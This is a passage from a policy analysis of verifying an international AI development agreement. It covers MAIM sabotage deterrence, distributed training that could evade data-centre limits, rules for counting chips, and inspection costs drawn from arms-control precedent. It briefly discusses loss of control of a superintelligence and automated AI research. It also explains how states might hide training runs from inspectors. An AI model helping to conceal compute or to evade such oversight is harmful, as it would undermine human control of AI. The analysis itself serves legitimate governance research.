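Still, the treaty held Japan to three-fifths of American battleship tonnage for fourteen years, which is why many Japanese naval officers wanted Japan to withdraw. When the limits ended, the United States had far more industry than Japan and eventually outbuilt it by a wide margin. An unlimited race from 1922 would probably not have served Japan's rivals better, unless Congress had been willing to pay for one.

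The naval comparison makes an AI agreement look safer in one respect than it would be. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, its first battleship beyond the old limits, in November 1937, and the ship joined the fleet in December 1941. The other powers had two years' notice of Japan's withdrawal, then five more years before they had to face the ship. A state that left a chip agreement with its data centres intact could begin a prohibited training run the same day.

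R Street Institute also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to its abilities. That is a good reason not to base a treaty on parameters. But tonnage measured the steel that navies needed for fighting power, not fighting power itself, and H100-equivalents could similarly measure the computing power needed for AI. R Street does not discuss chips or their location, so its argument does not rule this out.

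### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

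The idea is that a state close to building a superintelligence would frighten its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the system could destroy everyone. The rivals would want to stop the project before it finished. They would start by spying on it and could then sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with a model. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would have little reason to begin, and might accept inspections to show that it hadn't.

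The most important activity to deter is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. MAIM would not prevent ordinary AI development.

Sabotage is a credible threat only if rivals can find and damage the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger cities, and they want governments to know where high-end chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. They think the largest data centres are exposed anyway, because their heat makes them hard to build underground.

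*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that critics often confuse. The first is a prediction that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that people try to make such a standoff more stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still prefer a treaty.

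### What critics say about sabotage

MIRI argues that MAIM lacks a clear red line that rivals could monitor. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think developers' reliance on AI to write code may already show the early stages. Once AI did all the research, rivals might have very little time to act. They could ask for inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because the threat of attack is supposed to secure the inspections, and a state needs inspections to know when to attack.

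It also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, which he admits were few, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that expects to gain world dominance may accept the delay, and its rivals would have to threaten much wider attacks.

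*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objects that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. The paper also calls the threat unilateral and coercive, and warns that poor intelligence could lead to an attack on a project that was not close to success. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether either side could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

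Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least reduce surprises. Most projections suggest that a recursion would take months or years, which leaves time to act. They don't think the line has to be precise, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response. They answer Wildeford and Delaney that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

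Their reply on delay is weaker. They argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both may be true, but neither would stop the project. That leaves physical attack, which everyone hopes to avoid. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to spies and hackers, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

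Some analysts would instead make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient, so that no government has to panic about a rival's progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, which needs projects to stay vulnerable. The Carnegie coalition also conflicts with MAIM. Its supporters see an advantage in spreading data centres across allied countries, because the network would be harder to disable than a single site.

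The best case for an agreement starts from Hendrycks and Khoja's concession that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. They want states to confirm where chips are and to let AI-assisted inspectors into data centres. They see deterrence as a way to reach such arrangements, since suspicious states won't accept inspections without pressure. A treaty could supply the clear line that MAIM lacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects, and that governments could deliberately improve both abilities.

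States would still need to make threats under a treaty. MIRI cites a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, in which countries that had agreed to halt AI development would be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban. But states would first agree on the limits and send inspectors, so a government would know what could provoke an attack and could show that it had complied.

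MAIM depends more on where chips are located than the other alternatives to a treaty do. Its threats require large, visible data centres in known places, preferably far from cities. If a developer could train a dangerous model on chips scattered among hundreds of ordinary buildings, its rivals would have no obvious target and might not even know the project existed.

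## Whether location still limits what chips can do

Since 2023, engineers have found ways to train models on chips that are far apart. Such training would undermine a limit on the size of data centres, just as renting chips abroad undermines a limit on the chips within a country's borders.

### Why chips in training have to communicate

Developers train a model in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's parameters to predict that text better, and make the change. When many chips share the work, each usually processes part of the batch, so they must combine their results before the next step. The newsletter Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second. The data they exchange, called gradients, include a number for every parameter in the model.

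An ordinary internet connection cannot carry that much traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. A single exchange would take about eight days, so the whole run, with some 235,000 exchanges, would take 5,000 years.

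*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups who might train across distant sites anyway. Large cloud companies can link their own data centres, while volunteers can pool their chips over the internet. The volunteers can't afford connections as fast as the companies', so they have to send less data.

### Paying for faster connections

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what it would take to train one very large model at 23 sites across the eastern United States. The sites would use 10 gigawatts in total and complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest at the time, in about 100 days. A model that large can learn from very large batches, so each step would take almost five seconds. The sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second at each step to keep training from taking more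 than 5 per cent longer.

Distance is a minor problem, since a signal would need only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Bandwidth is a bigger problem, because each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. But the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so the model should be just as good.

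Companies have tried smaller versions of this. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. It expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough electricity, because distant sites need more permits and more complicated engineering. A government that wanted to break an agreement would care less about convenience, but it would have to lay a great deal of fibre between sites it wanted to keep secret, so methods that need less bandwidth would suit it better.

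### Sending less data

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, H. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved. If there are M sites, θ is the set of parameters they all started from, and θₘ is what site m has after H steps, the average change is

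Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

A second calculation uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the result. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers raised H to as much as 500 with only a small loss of performance. Developers can also round the numbers they send, send only the largest changes and keep the rest for later, or send part of the model while the chips continue training.

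These savings come with less efficient training, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies the poorer quality of the combined update as the method's main limitation. Epoch AI calculates from published tests that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much for the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a developer would need about 1.8 times as much at 20 sites and 6 times as much at 10,000.

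More recent tests with eight sites are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using eight separate groups of Google's chips. The model averaged 69.8 on language tests, compared with 70.1 for a model trained in the ordinary way, and its training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

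In this version no group waits for the others. A central server, which runs on ordinary processors, merges whatever updates have arrived and sends back the result. The groups can use different generations of chip, and new ones can join partway through. When one group fails, the rest carry on. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight groups spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a single large system. Douillard and colleagues wanted to cope with faulty hardware, but the same design would help a government training at secret sites, because if inspectors found and closed one site, the others could continue.

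### Splitting one run among twenty data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how pooling chips across sites would affect a limit on site size. If a large training run needs 100,000 H100s in one place, inspectors can concentrate on the few data centres of that size. If a developer could pool chips, it might instead use 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and inspectors would have to watch every site of that smaller size. They call splitting a training run in this way "structured training", after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement.

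They suppose for illustration that the split makes the run 30 per cent more expensive. A government willing to violate an international agreement could easily pay that, and the conclusion would hold even if the figure were much larger. Under the speed assumptions in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s at one site could match the largest training runs of late 2025 in about 58 days. A 30 per cent penalty would lengthen that to 76 days, and the 1.8-fold penalty extrapolated from Epoch AI's figures would lengthen it to about 105. With the larger penalty, a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five hours instead of three.

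How much of this has been demonstrated depends on the size of the training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented run over the internet. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and software scored each participant's updates to exclude bad ones. An average of about 17 groups contributed at a time, with a maximum of 20. The table compares the result with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in single clusters. The FLOP figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

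| Model | Where it trained | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 33% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 3 × 10²³ | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 5 × 10²³ | 67% |
| LLM360 K2 | Single cluster | 5 × 10²³ | 66% |
| Llama 2 70B | Single cluster | 8 × 10²³ | 66% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 on some tests and somewhat worse on several others, with a similar amount of computation. The groups spent 20 minutes computing in each round and about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82 per cent. These percentages reflect only waiting time, not any harm from exchanging updates less often. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison with other models is not fully controlled, and better training data could be hiding some of that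 harm.

The model is not impressive by the standards of 2026. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might now find it old-fashioned. Macrocosmos later announced distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters in *Orion-100B*, so a later run may have produced a larger model. That is the developer's own claim, and the parameter count alone does not show how much computation the training took.

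Training Covenant-72B took about half the FLOP at which the MIRI draft's prohibition would begin, and about a thousandth of what the largest runs of late 2025 used. An agreement with a low limit should therefore assume that pooling chips over slow connections works. If the limit were a hundred or a thousand times higher, the claim that pooled chips could reach it would rest on extrapolation. Douillard and colleagues think their method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, but their tests stopped at 9 billion parameters.

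Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has recently grown fivefold a year. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The difficulty of gathering chips makes hobbyists less of a concern for regulators, but a government would not need volunteers. The 100,000 H100s in the twenty-site example were less than 1 per cent of the world's compute in January 2026.

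### Training that needs little communication

Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which chips can make using a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. Chips that make attempts do much the same work as chips that serve customers, so inspectors might struggle to tell them apart.

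The MIRI draft would use slower cables to stop large training runs at declared sites, and these cables could also make pooling difficult there. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting only the connection to the outside world, so that a group of 128 chips, for example, could still communicate quickly with one another.

The Covenant-72B figures suggest that a limit on a site's internet bandwidth could block this kind of training while still letting the chips serve text to customers. After compression, each group's update was about 2 gigabytes. A group that received updates from 19 others would have to download about 37 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of roughly 240 megabits a second. Over a 1-megabit connection, downloading one round of updates would take about three and a half days. Eight chips that each generated 1,000 tokens a second would send less than 1 megabit a second. Merging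 the updates on a server first would greatly reduce the training traffic, and customers who sent images or video would need a higher limit. Even so, the gap is wide enough that inspectors could probably set a useful limit, though it would not affect sites they had not found.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Running a trained model on a distant chip is much easier than pooling that chip with others for training, because the customer only has to send a request and receive an answer. Whoever runs the site can also cut off a customer on another continent.

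In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often foreign companies run a country's data centres. In mid-2024, they asked an AI search tool a standard question about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and found projects in 123. For each project, they recorded the operator's nationality, the investment and more than 20 other details. Few projects disclose their chips, so they used investment, which totalled $360 billion, as a rough measure of compute.

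| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these made up nearly half the investment because American sites are much larger. Measured by investment, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in 8. Richardson and colleagues say foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the investment, but this seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49 per cent.

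The data have serious gaps. More than a third of the investment had no known operator, and projects in China were badly under-reported. Many of the sites were only planned, and most were not specifically for AI. The review also looked at who runs a site, which is not always the company that owns the chips.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the American government could claim some legal authority over. They start from an outside estimate that 54 per cent of it is in the United States, then add the American-operated part of the rest:

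0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

With Epoch AI's newer shares for AI chips, the same calculation gives about 82 per cent, assuming American companies run 56 per cent of the compute in third countries and none in China. By ChinaTalk's estimate, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise China's share from 10 to about 12.5 per cent.

Under international law a government can regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad, so two governments may give one data centre contradictory orders. Which order prevails will depend on the company's cooperation, any agreement between the governments and what each can enforce. People who oppose an agreed allocation may still find authority over companies' operations abroad useful. Richardson and colleagues call it perhaps the most far-reaching tool, after export controls, that the United States has for influencing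 AI abroad. It would also cover chips that have already left the country, although Washington would probably have to negotiate with the host governments.

### Three ways to count the same chips

A share cap has to assign every chip to some state. Suppose an American company owns and runs a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4 per cent of a world total of 15 million. French companies rent two-thirds of the site's capacity and German companies rent the rest.

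| Rule | Whose total includes the site | A way to evade the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | United Arab Emirates: 600,000 | The United States puts chips abroad and uses them remotely |
| Owner | United States: 600,000 | The American company sells the chips to an Emirati fund and leases them back |
| User | France: 400,000; Germany: 200,000 | An American developer rents through a European subsidiary |

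Counting chips by territory is the easiest method to check, since inspectors can visit the building and count them. But the American company could let its European contracts expire and rent the whole site to a developer in California. The United States would then gain the use of 600,000 H100-equivalents while its official total stayed the same, and the Emirates might reach their own limit even if no Emirati company had used the chips.

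A rule based on ownership would catch that, but owners can restructure to get around it. If an Emirati fund bought 51 per cent of the site, a majority-ownership test would assign all 600,000 to the Emirates, even if the American company still ran every server. Drafters could instead base the rule on which company decides who may use the chips. The American export rule of November 2026 does something similar when it traces a customer to its ultimate parent. Under a control test, inspectors would need to read contracts as well as count hardware, and some contracts would divide control so that no company was clearly in charge.

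Counting chips by user comes closest to measuring who benefits from them at a given moment, but it is also the hardest method to apply. Customers change from hour to hour, so the parties would have to average over several months, and they would need the operator's customer records. The rule would also have to define the user as whoever chooses what the chips run, because a French company might use the site to answer questions from people in Brazil. If half the site were unrented, 300,000 H100-equivalents would count towards no state's total, and a government could build up a reserve that way. The agreement could assign idle chips to their owner.

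For a cap meant to prevent a decisive lead, the best single rule is probably to count chips by owner, meaning whoever controls their operation. The American company could reassign all the chips its European customers are using within hours, so counting by user would greatly understate the computing power the United States could have in a crisis. However, the Emirates, where the chips are, could cut the electricity or send in soldiers, and an ownership rule would not account for that.

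A stricter cap would count each chip towards every state that hosts, controls or uses it. The 600,000 would then appear in both the American and Emirati totals, and the French and German totals would include the shares their companies rented. The United States could no longer escape the limit by moving chips or changing their owner on paper while an American company still controlled them. The national totals would add up to more than the world has, but this would not matter if the agreement compared each total with the actual world stock. However, small countries might refuse to host data centres that used up their own allowance. If Washington does stop American companies from building overseas, as Trump said in November, the American totals by territory and by ownership would gradually converge, and the choice of rule would matter less.

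### What distance changes for each plan

Consolidation still makes sense when chips can work together from far apart, but its success depends on how many chips go undeclared. A small undeclared site that is harmless alone may be useful when linked with nineteen others. The MIRI draft's definition of a cluster already covers chips that work together over a network, but an inspector who found one modest group would still have to find out whether it was connected to others elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, as well as looking for data centres.

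Remote use of chips would weaken a share cap more, because a country could meet a purely territorial limit and still use most of the world's compute. Drafters would have to make the cap cover the compute a country controls or uses, and both are much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

A jointly owned AI project could pool chips at four sites, each in a different country, to train a single model. With fast fibre, the delay would be small. But in DiLoCo and most similar methods, every site has a complete copy of the model, so a host that seized its site would get the whole model, though only a quarter of the chips. The project could instead divide the model so that each country held only some of its layers. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way over the internet, but that is far smaller than such a project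 would want.

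## What verification costs with few sites and with many

Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to monitor declared sites so that no chip arrived or left unrecorded, check what the chips were doing, and search for undeclared chips. Gathering the chips into fewer sites makes monitoring much cheaper, but it saves less on checking how the chips are used and very little on searching for undeclared ones. That search has become more important now that developers can pool chips across distant sites.

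| Job | What drives the cost | Saving from fewer sites |
|---|---|---|
| Watching declared sites | Number of sites | Large |
| Checking how the chips are used | Number of chips and the training limit | Small |
| Searching for undeclared chips | Territory to search and the smallest cluster that matters | Very little |

### Staffing the declared sites

Suppose every declared site has ten resident inspectors. An agreement with 20 sites would need 200 inspectors, and one with 2,000 sites would need 20,000. Both would also need other people to look for hidden chips.

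Ten inspectors per site is a modest number. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At thirty per site, the total would be 600 inspectors with few sites and 60,000 with many.

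Inspectors also need support staff. The United States authorised 112 people for about 45 inspections in the first 120 days of the CFE Treaty. Of these, 47 were team leaders, linguists or weapons specialists, and the other 65 handled work such as planning, transport and administration. At that ratio, an agency with 200 inspectors would have about 480 staff in total, and one with 20,000 inspectors would have about 48,000.

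The salaries would be small compared with the value of the chips. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. At those rates, 200 inspectors would cost $16 million to $26 million a year, and 20,000 would cost $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion. Even $2.6 billion is only about 0.5% of what the world's AI compute would have cost in January 2026 at H100 prices.

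Recruiting inspectors would be harder with many sites. The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors, and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Many inspectors would not need those engineers' skills, because they would be counting chips and checking seals. But every site would need access to some people who could recognise a disguised training run, and it would be much easier to hire enough of them for 20 sites than for a much larger number.

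An agreement with thousands of sites would probably rely on visits instead of resident inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (MIRI cites 700), or about 2.3 per facility. At the same rate, 2,000 data centres would receive about 4,600 visits a year. If each visit took five inspectors one week, and each inspector worked 45 weeks a year, the visits would require about 510 inspectors. That is only two and a half times as many as a few sites with resident inspectors would need.

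A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run at the MIRI draft's limit in a little over a day, so an inspector who came every five months would probably miss it. Cameras, seals and power meters would have to provide most of the evidence, and inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with them.

International organisations have more experience with remote monitoring equipment than national inspection teams do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that inspectors working for an institution used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to one another. The IAEA has permanent cameras and seals at declared facilities, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests has a network of 337 facilities.

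This difference may partly reflect what the treaties covered. Nuclear material often stays in one place, where a camera can watch it, whereas tanks move around. The comparison therefore doesn't show that creating an institution makes remote monitoring cheap or reliable.

The number of parties also affects who inspects. In the same data, 95 per cent of bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors, while 47 per cent of multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution. An agreement between the United States and China alone could follow the bilateral pattern, especially with few sites. If dozens of states hosted chips, sending inspectors to one another would soon become unmanageable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would continuously monitor data such as power use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want some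 anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

### Checking how the chips are used

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they have to find out what the chips have computed. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can, for instance by rerunning some of the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a prohibited run.

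A low training limit makes verification very demanding. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03 per cent of them to rule out one such run.

Spreading the chips out does not make the task easier. Suppose the same chips were split among 100 sites, with 1,000 at each. Every site could leave 3 per cent of its hours unexplained without having enough for a prohibited run. But a state that pooled those hours across all the sites would have enough for about a hundred such runs, so inspectors would need the same strict standard. This part of the cost therefore depends much more on the total number of chips than on the number of sites.

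The share of hours that inspectors can leave unexplained depends even more on the limit the agreement sets. If it allowed runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, that share would be about 3 per cent at the large site. This is still a high standard, but it leaves room for broken equipment and poor records.

Rerunning work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the operator's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Software that recognises training from signs such as power use and network traffic would be less intrusive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. If its error rate were the same for all kinds of work, it would raise about 50 false alarms a day at a site that ran 1,000 ordinary jobs daily. Nobody has systematically tested such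 software against operators who disguise their training.

A physical limit on data traffic between groups of chips may be the cheapest check, because inspectors would not need to understand each computing job. They would have to install the equipment that enforces the limit and make sure nobody bypassed it. Having fewer sites would save inspectors some travel, but the amount of equipment would still depend on the number of chips.

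### Finding undeclared chips

MIRI's notes on its draft suggest that clusters get much harder to find as they get smaller. The table lists MIRI's judgments alongside a rough estimate of each cluster's power use, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of power for the server and cooling.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | How hard to find, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
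| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Uncertain |
| Below 100 | Below 140 kilowatts | May be quite hard |

MIRI thinks governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, and that intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are. MIRI gives no measured detection rates. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a site with the same computing power would use less electricity and be harder to notice.

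Satellite images support MIRI's view of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that these sites' huge chillers are hard to hide. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity fairly closely by combining images with permits and hardware specifications. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that backup generators and electrical substations are also visible from above. When published images do not reveal a site, the analysts look for its address in documents such as building permits. This works when a company has announced a data centre, but a government that wanted to hide one could keep the permit secret.

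Satellite images can also reveal errors in what companies report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and what was happening on the ground. The researchers already knew about both sites, so this is better evidence for monitoring declared sites than for finding secret ones.

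Power use is a weaker clue for small clusters. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly what 100 H100s would need, and would be easy to miss among ordinary commercial buildings. Climate simulations and financial modelling can also use power much as AI training does. Ansari found no published study of how often a search based on power use would raise false alarms.

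Inspectors could also use chip sales to estimate the number of undeclared chips. They would subtract the chips at declared sites from the total that factories had made, and allow for breakages. Having fewer sites would help a little, because inspectors could count the declared chips faster and more accurately, but past production figures would still be uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Sales records alone would not show whether that many chips were in 13 sites of 100,000 or in more than 80,000 clusters of 16.

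Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and rewards for whistleblowers to work well, in addition to chip tracking. An informant can report a cluster of any size, and the cost of interviews and rewards does not depend on the number of declared sites.

Governments would do some of the searching themselves, with satellites, intercepted communications and customs data. An agreement could help by forbidding states to interfere with this monitoring or hide what they were doing. *Inspections and Verification*, from a report to the US Congress on the CFE Treaty, describes both prohibitions in Article XV of that treaty, which had 22 signatories. This is a multilateral precedent, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in bilateral treaties and say that including one in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel.

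Lowering the size at which a cluster counts would also make the search more expensive. The CFE negotiators faced a similar choice over the Mi-26, a large unarmed Soviet transport helicopter. Some NATO governments wanted to include it because it could carry armed troops. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that they dropped the idea partly because of verification. The helicopters were all over the Soviet Union, and a base could have become subject to inspection just for having a few of them. An AI agreement that counted single chips would likewise give inspectors a reason to enter almost any office or laboratory.

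### How inspection quotas reward merging

The CFE Treaty tied the number of inspections to the number of places and units that states declared, which its *Protocol on Inspection* calls "objects of verification". An object was usually a brigade, a regiment, an air wing or a separately located battalion that held weapons the treaty limited, but storage sites and military airfields could also count.

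In the first 120 days, each state had to accept inspections of up to 20 per cent of its objects. The quota then fell to 10 per cent a year for the three years of cuts, because inspectors could also watch weapons being destroyed, with no quota on those visits. It returned to 20 per cent for the next 120 days, so that inspectors could check the results, and was 15 per cent a year after that.

A state with fewer objects therefore received fewer inspections. During the negotiations the Soviet Union had indicated it would have about 1,500 objects, but the data it handed over in November 1990 listed fewer than 1,000. At 20 per cent, its first quota would have fallen from about 300 inspections to fewer than 200. Soviet diplomats explained that the army had moved equipment beyond the Urals, which left some units with nothing to inspect. The Soviet military had also assigned 813 tanks to new coastal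 defence units and claimed that the treaty did not cover them. The dispute over these figures and transfers delayed ratification.

This does not prove that the Soviet Union reorganised its forces to avoid inspectors, though the rule gave it a reason to. The definition of an object created a smaller incentive. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a state could treat battalions as part of their brigade if they were within 15 kilometres of it or of one another. A brigade with three battalions nearby could then count as one object instead of four.

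An AI agreement that copied the quotas would reward consolidation in the same way. At 15 per cent a year, a state with 2,000 declared sites would receive 300 inspections, and a state with the same chips at 20 sites would receive three. The share of chips at inspected sites would be similar, but the inspectors would have much less time for each chip. The CFE protocol allowed a team at most 48 hours at a declared site, whatever its size.

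Under such a rule, cheating would also be less risky at one large site than across many small ones. Suppose a violation needed a twentieth of the state's chips. If the state had 20 large sites and used one of them, three random inspections a year would have a 15 per cent chance of reaching it. If it had 2,000 small sites and used 100 of them, 300 random inspections would almost certainly reach at least one, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the violation from the small part of it at that site. Random sampling therefore suits many small sites better than a few large ones, which need continuous monitoring by inspectors or instruments.

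The CFE Treaty had no permanent inspectors. Governments had proposed permanent observation posts, monitoring at factory gates and sophisticated electronic tags, but SIPRI notes that the final agreement left them out. Cost was one reason, along with a desire for simplicity. Permanent monitoring was practical at one missile factory in each country but would have been far more expensive at hundreds of military units.

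The treaty's rules for searching undeclared places would transfer even less well. A state could ask for a "challenge inspection" of any area up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. After the cuts, up to 23 per cent of a state's inspection quota could go to challenges, with a minimum of one a year. The state with 2,000 AI sites would have to accept up to 69 challenges a year and the state with 20 sites only one, even if the two had equally large territories in which to hide chips.

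An AI agreement should therefore set the number of challenge inspections separately, perhaps according to how many chips are missing from the sales records. It would also need a stricter rule on refusals. Under the CFE Treaty, a government could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited weapons. The accompanying analysis suggests that a government that kept refusing would be acting in bad faith, but under a similar rule in an AI agreement, it would have had time to move the chips by then.

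### Three inspections or seven

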